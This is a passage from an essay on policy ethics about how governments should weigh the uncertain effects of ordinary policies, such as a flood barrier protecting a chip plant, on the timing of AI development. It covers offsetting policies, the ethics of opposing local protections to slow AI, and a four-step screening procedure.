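expected value = D₁ + D₂ + (T₁ + T₂) × V × (2p − 1)

If T₁ and T₂ add up to zero, p drops out. If the charge does direct harm equivalent to 100 deaths, the pair is worth 400 lives, whatever anyone thinks about AI.

The match has to be fairly close. If the government misjudged the combined effect by more than 0.04 days, the uncertainty would again exceed 400 lives (0.2 × 0.04 × 50,000). A day gained and a day lost may also differ in value, for example if one policy slows only American developers and the other helps everyone. The charge might fall on people who get nothing from the barrier, and a later government could repeal the charge but keep the barrier.

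A government may not need exact pairs if it adopts many policies whose effects on AI point in different directions. Suppose it adopts 100 policies like the barrier, each with a direct benefit of 500 lives and each equally likely to speed AI up or slow it down by 0.1 days. By the square-root rule from Greaves's argument, their combined effect on AI is typically about 1 day (0.1 × √100), or around 10,000 lives in either direction. The direct benefits total 50,000 lives, so the programme as a whole is clearly worth having, although no single policy in it clearly is.

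This depends on some policies speeding AI up and others slowing it down. If all 100 policies favour growth and speed AI up, they do so by a total of 10 days, and the uncertainty is 100,000 lives, twice the direct benefit. A government that subsidises chips, power and factories together therefore has more reason to worry about its effect on AI than one with a varied programme.

### Whether anyone may oppose a flood barrier to slow AI

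Someone who is confident that p is 0.6 has an expected-value case for opposing the long barrier. Many people would find this outrageous. The residents never agreed to risk drowning so that AI might arrive 2.4 hours later, and they would bear a clear and immediate harm for a benefit that nobody can demonstrate. The same objection applies to keeping electricity expensive for poor households in order to slow data centers.

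*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* defends this reaction. Ordinary economic and medical decisions may have vast effects that we can't judge. For example, we don't know whether the loss of a habitat is good or bad for animal welfare, because we don't know whether the animals' lives would have been worth living. The essay argues that cluelessness should make us modest about such totals, but that we can have impartial reasons to help people without first estimating the welfare of the whole world. On this view, the residents' need for protection is a good reason to build the barrier, even though we can't work out its total effect on welfare.

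A consequentialist can reply that the people whom a badly timed AI would harm never agreed to it either. They are harder to identify than the residents, but their lives count for as much. Governments already impose small risks on some people to protect others, for example by routing dangerous cargo through one district instead of another. Rejecting consequentialism also isn't enough to avoid cluelessness. One of the contest's judges, in a comment that Tremlett passed on, said that any plausible moral view has to favour saving two drowning children over one, other things equal, and so needs some way of counting consequences that avoids cluelessness.

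Yet consequentialists also have strong reasons not to oppose the barrier, because damage to trust is a consequence. Suppose a campaign group believes that p is 0.6 and also wants an AI law that would delay superintelligence by 30 days. On the group's assumptions, the law is worth 300,000 lives (0.2 × 30 × 50,000) and blocking the barrier is worth 500 lives. If people learn that the group opposed the barrier, and this lowers the law's chance of passing by more than 0.17 percentage points, the group has done more harm than good by its own standard. Hiding the group's motive would increase the damage if people found out, and residents could not argue against a motive they didn't know about.

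The two sides still disagree in principle. If the stakes were high enough and secrecy were certain, a consequentialist would have to oppose the barrier, while a defender of the residents would not. In practice, secrecy is never certain, and people who want to slow AI can campaign openly for laws about AI. The legitimacy objection is much weaker when a government chooses between two designs that protect the residents almost equally well.

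### A screening procedure

For most policies, officials don't need to settle these questions. They can test the four links from policy to outcome in order and stop as soon as one makes the effect on AI negligible compared with the policy's direct effect.

1. Check whether the policy changes the input. If the plant's owner would have built a flood wall anyway, the barrier adds nothing to chip production and the test ends here.
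2. Check whether the input changes the amount of compute. If the world has 5% more packaging capacity than it can use, losing a plant with 3% of the total makes no difference. A carbon price that costs a data center less than 2% of its rent probably goes no further than this test either.
3. Convert the change in compute into days, using the largest plausible figure for T. Leave out compute that would only move to another country, unless the concern is which country leads.
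4. Work out how much a day would have to be worth to put the verdict in doubt, by dividing D by 0.2 × T and ignoring the signs.

For the long barrier, the last step gives 500 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 25,000 lives per day. Someone who thinks a day matters less than that can build the barrier without deciding whether faster AI is good.

The test often won't settle the question for people who think a day matters more. If a day is worth 170,000 lives, a shift of 21 minutes is enough to put 500 lives in doubt. These people will have to rely mostly on the first two tests, because they can ignore a change only if it is almost exactly zero.

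When a policy passes all four tests, the cheapest remedy is usually to redesign it to keep its direct benefit without affecting compute. The next option is an offsetting policy. Research is worth funding if the decision can wait or if many other decisions depend on the same question. If none of these is possible and p is close to 0.5, the government should choose the option with the larger direct benefit and publish its estimate of the effect on AI so that critics can challenge it.
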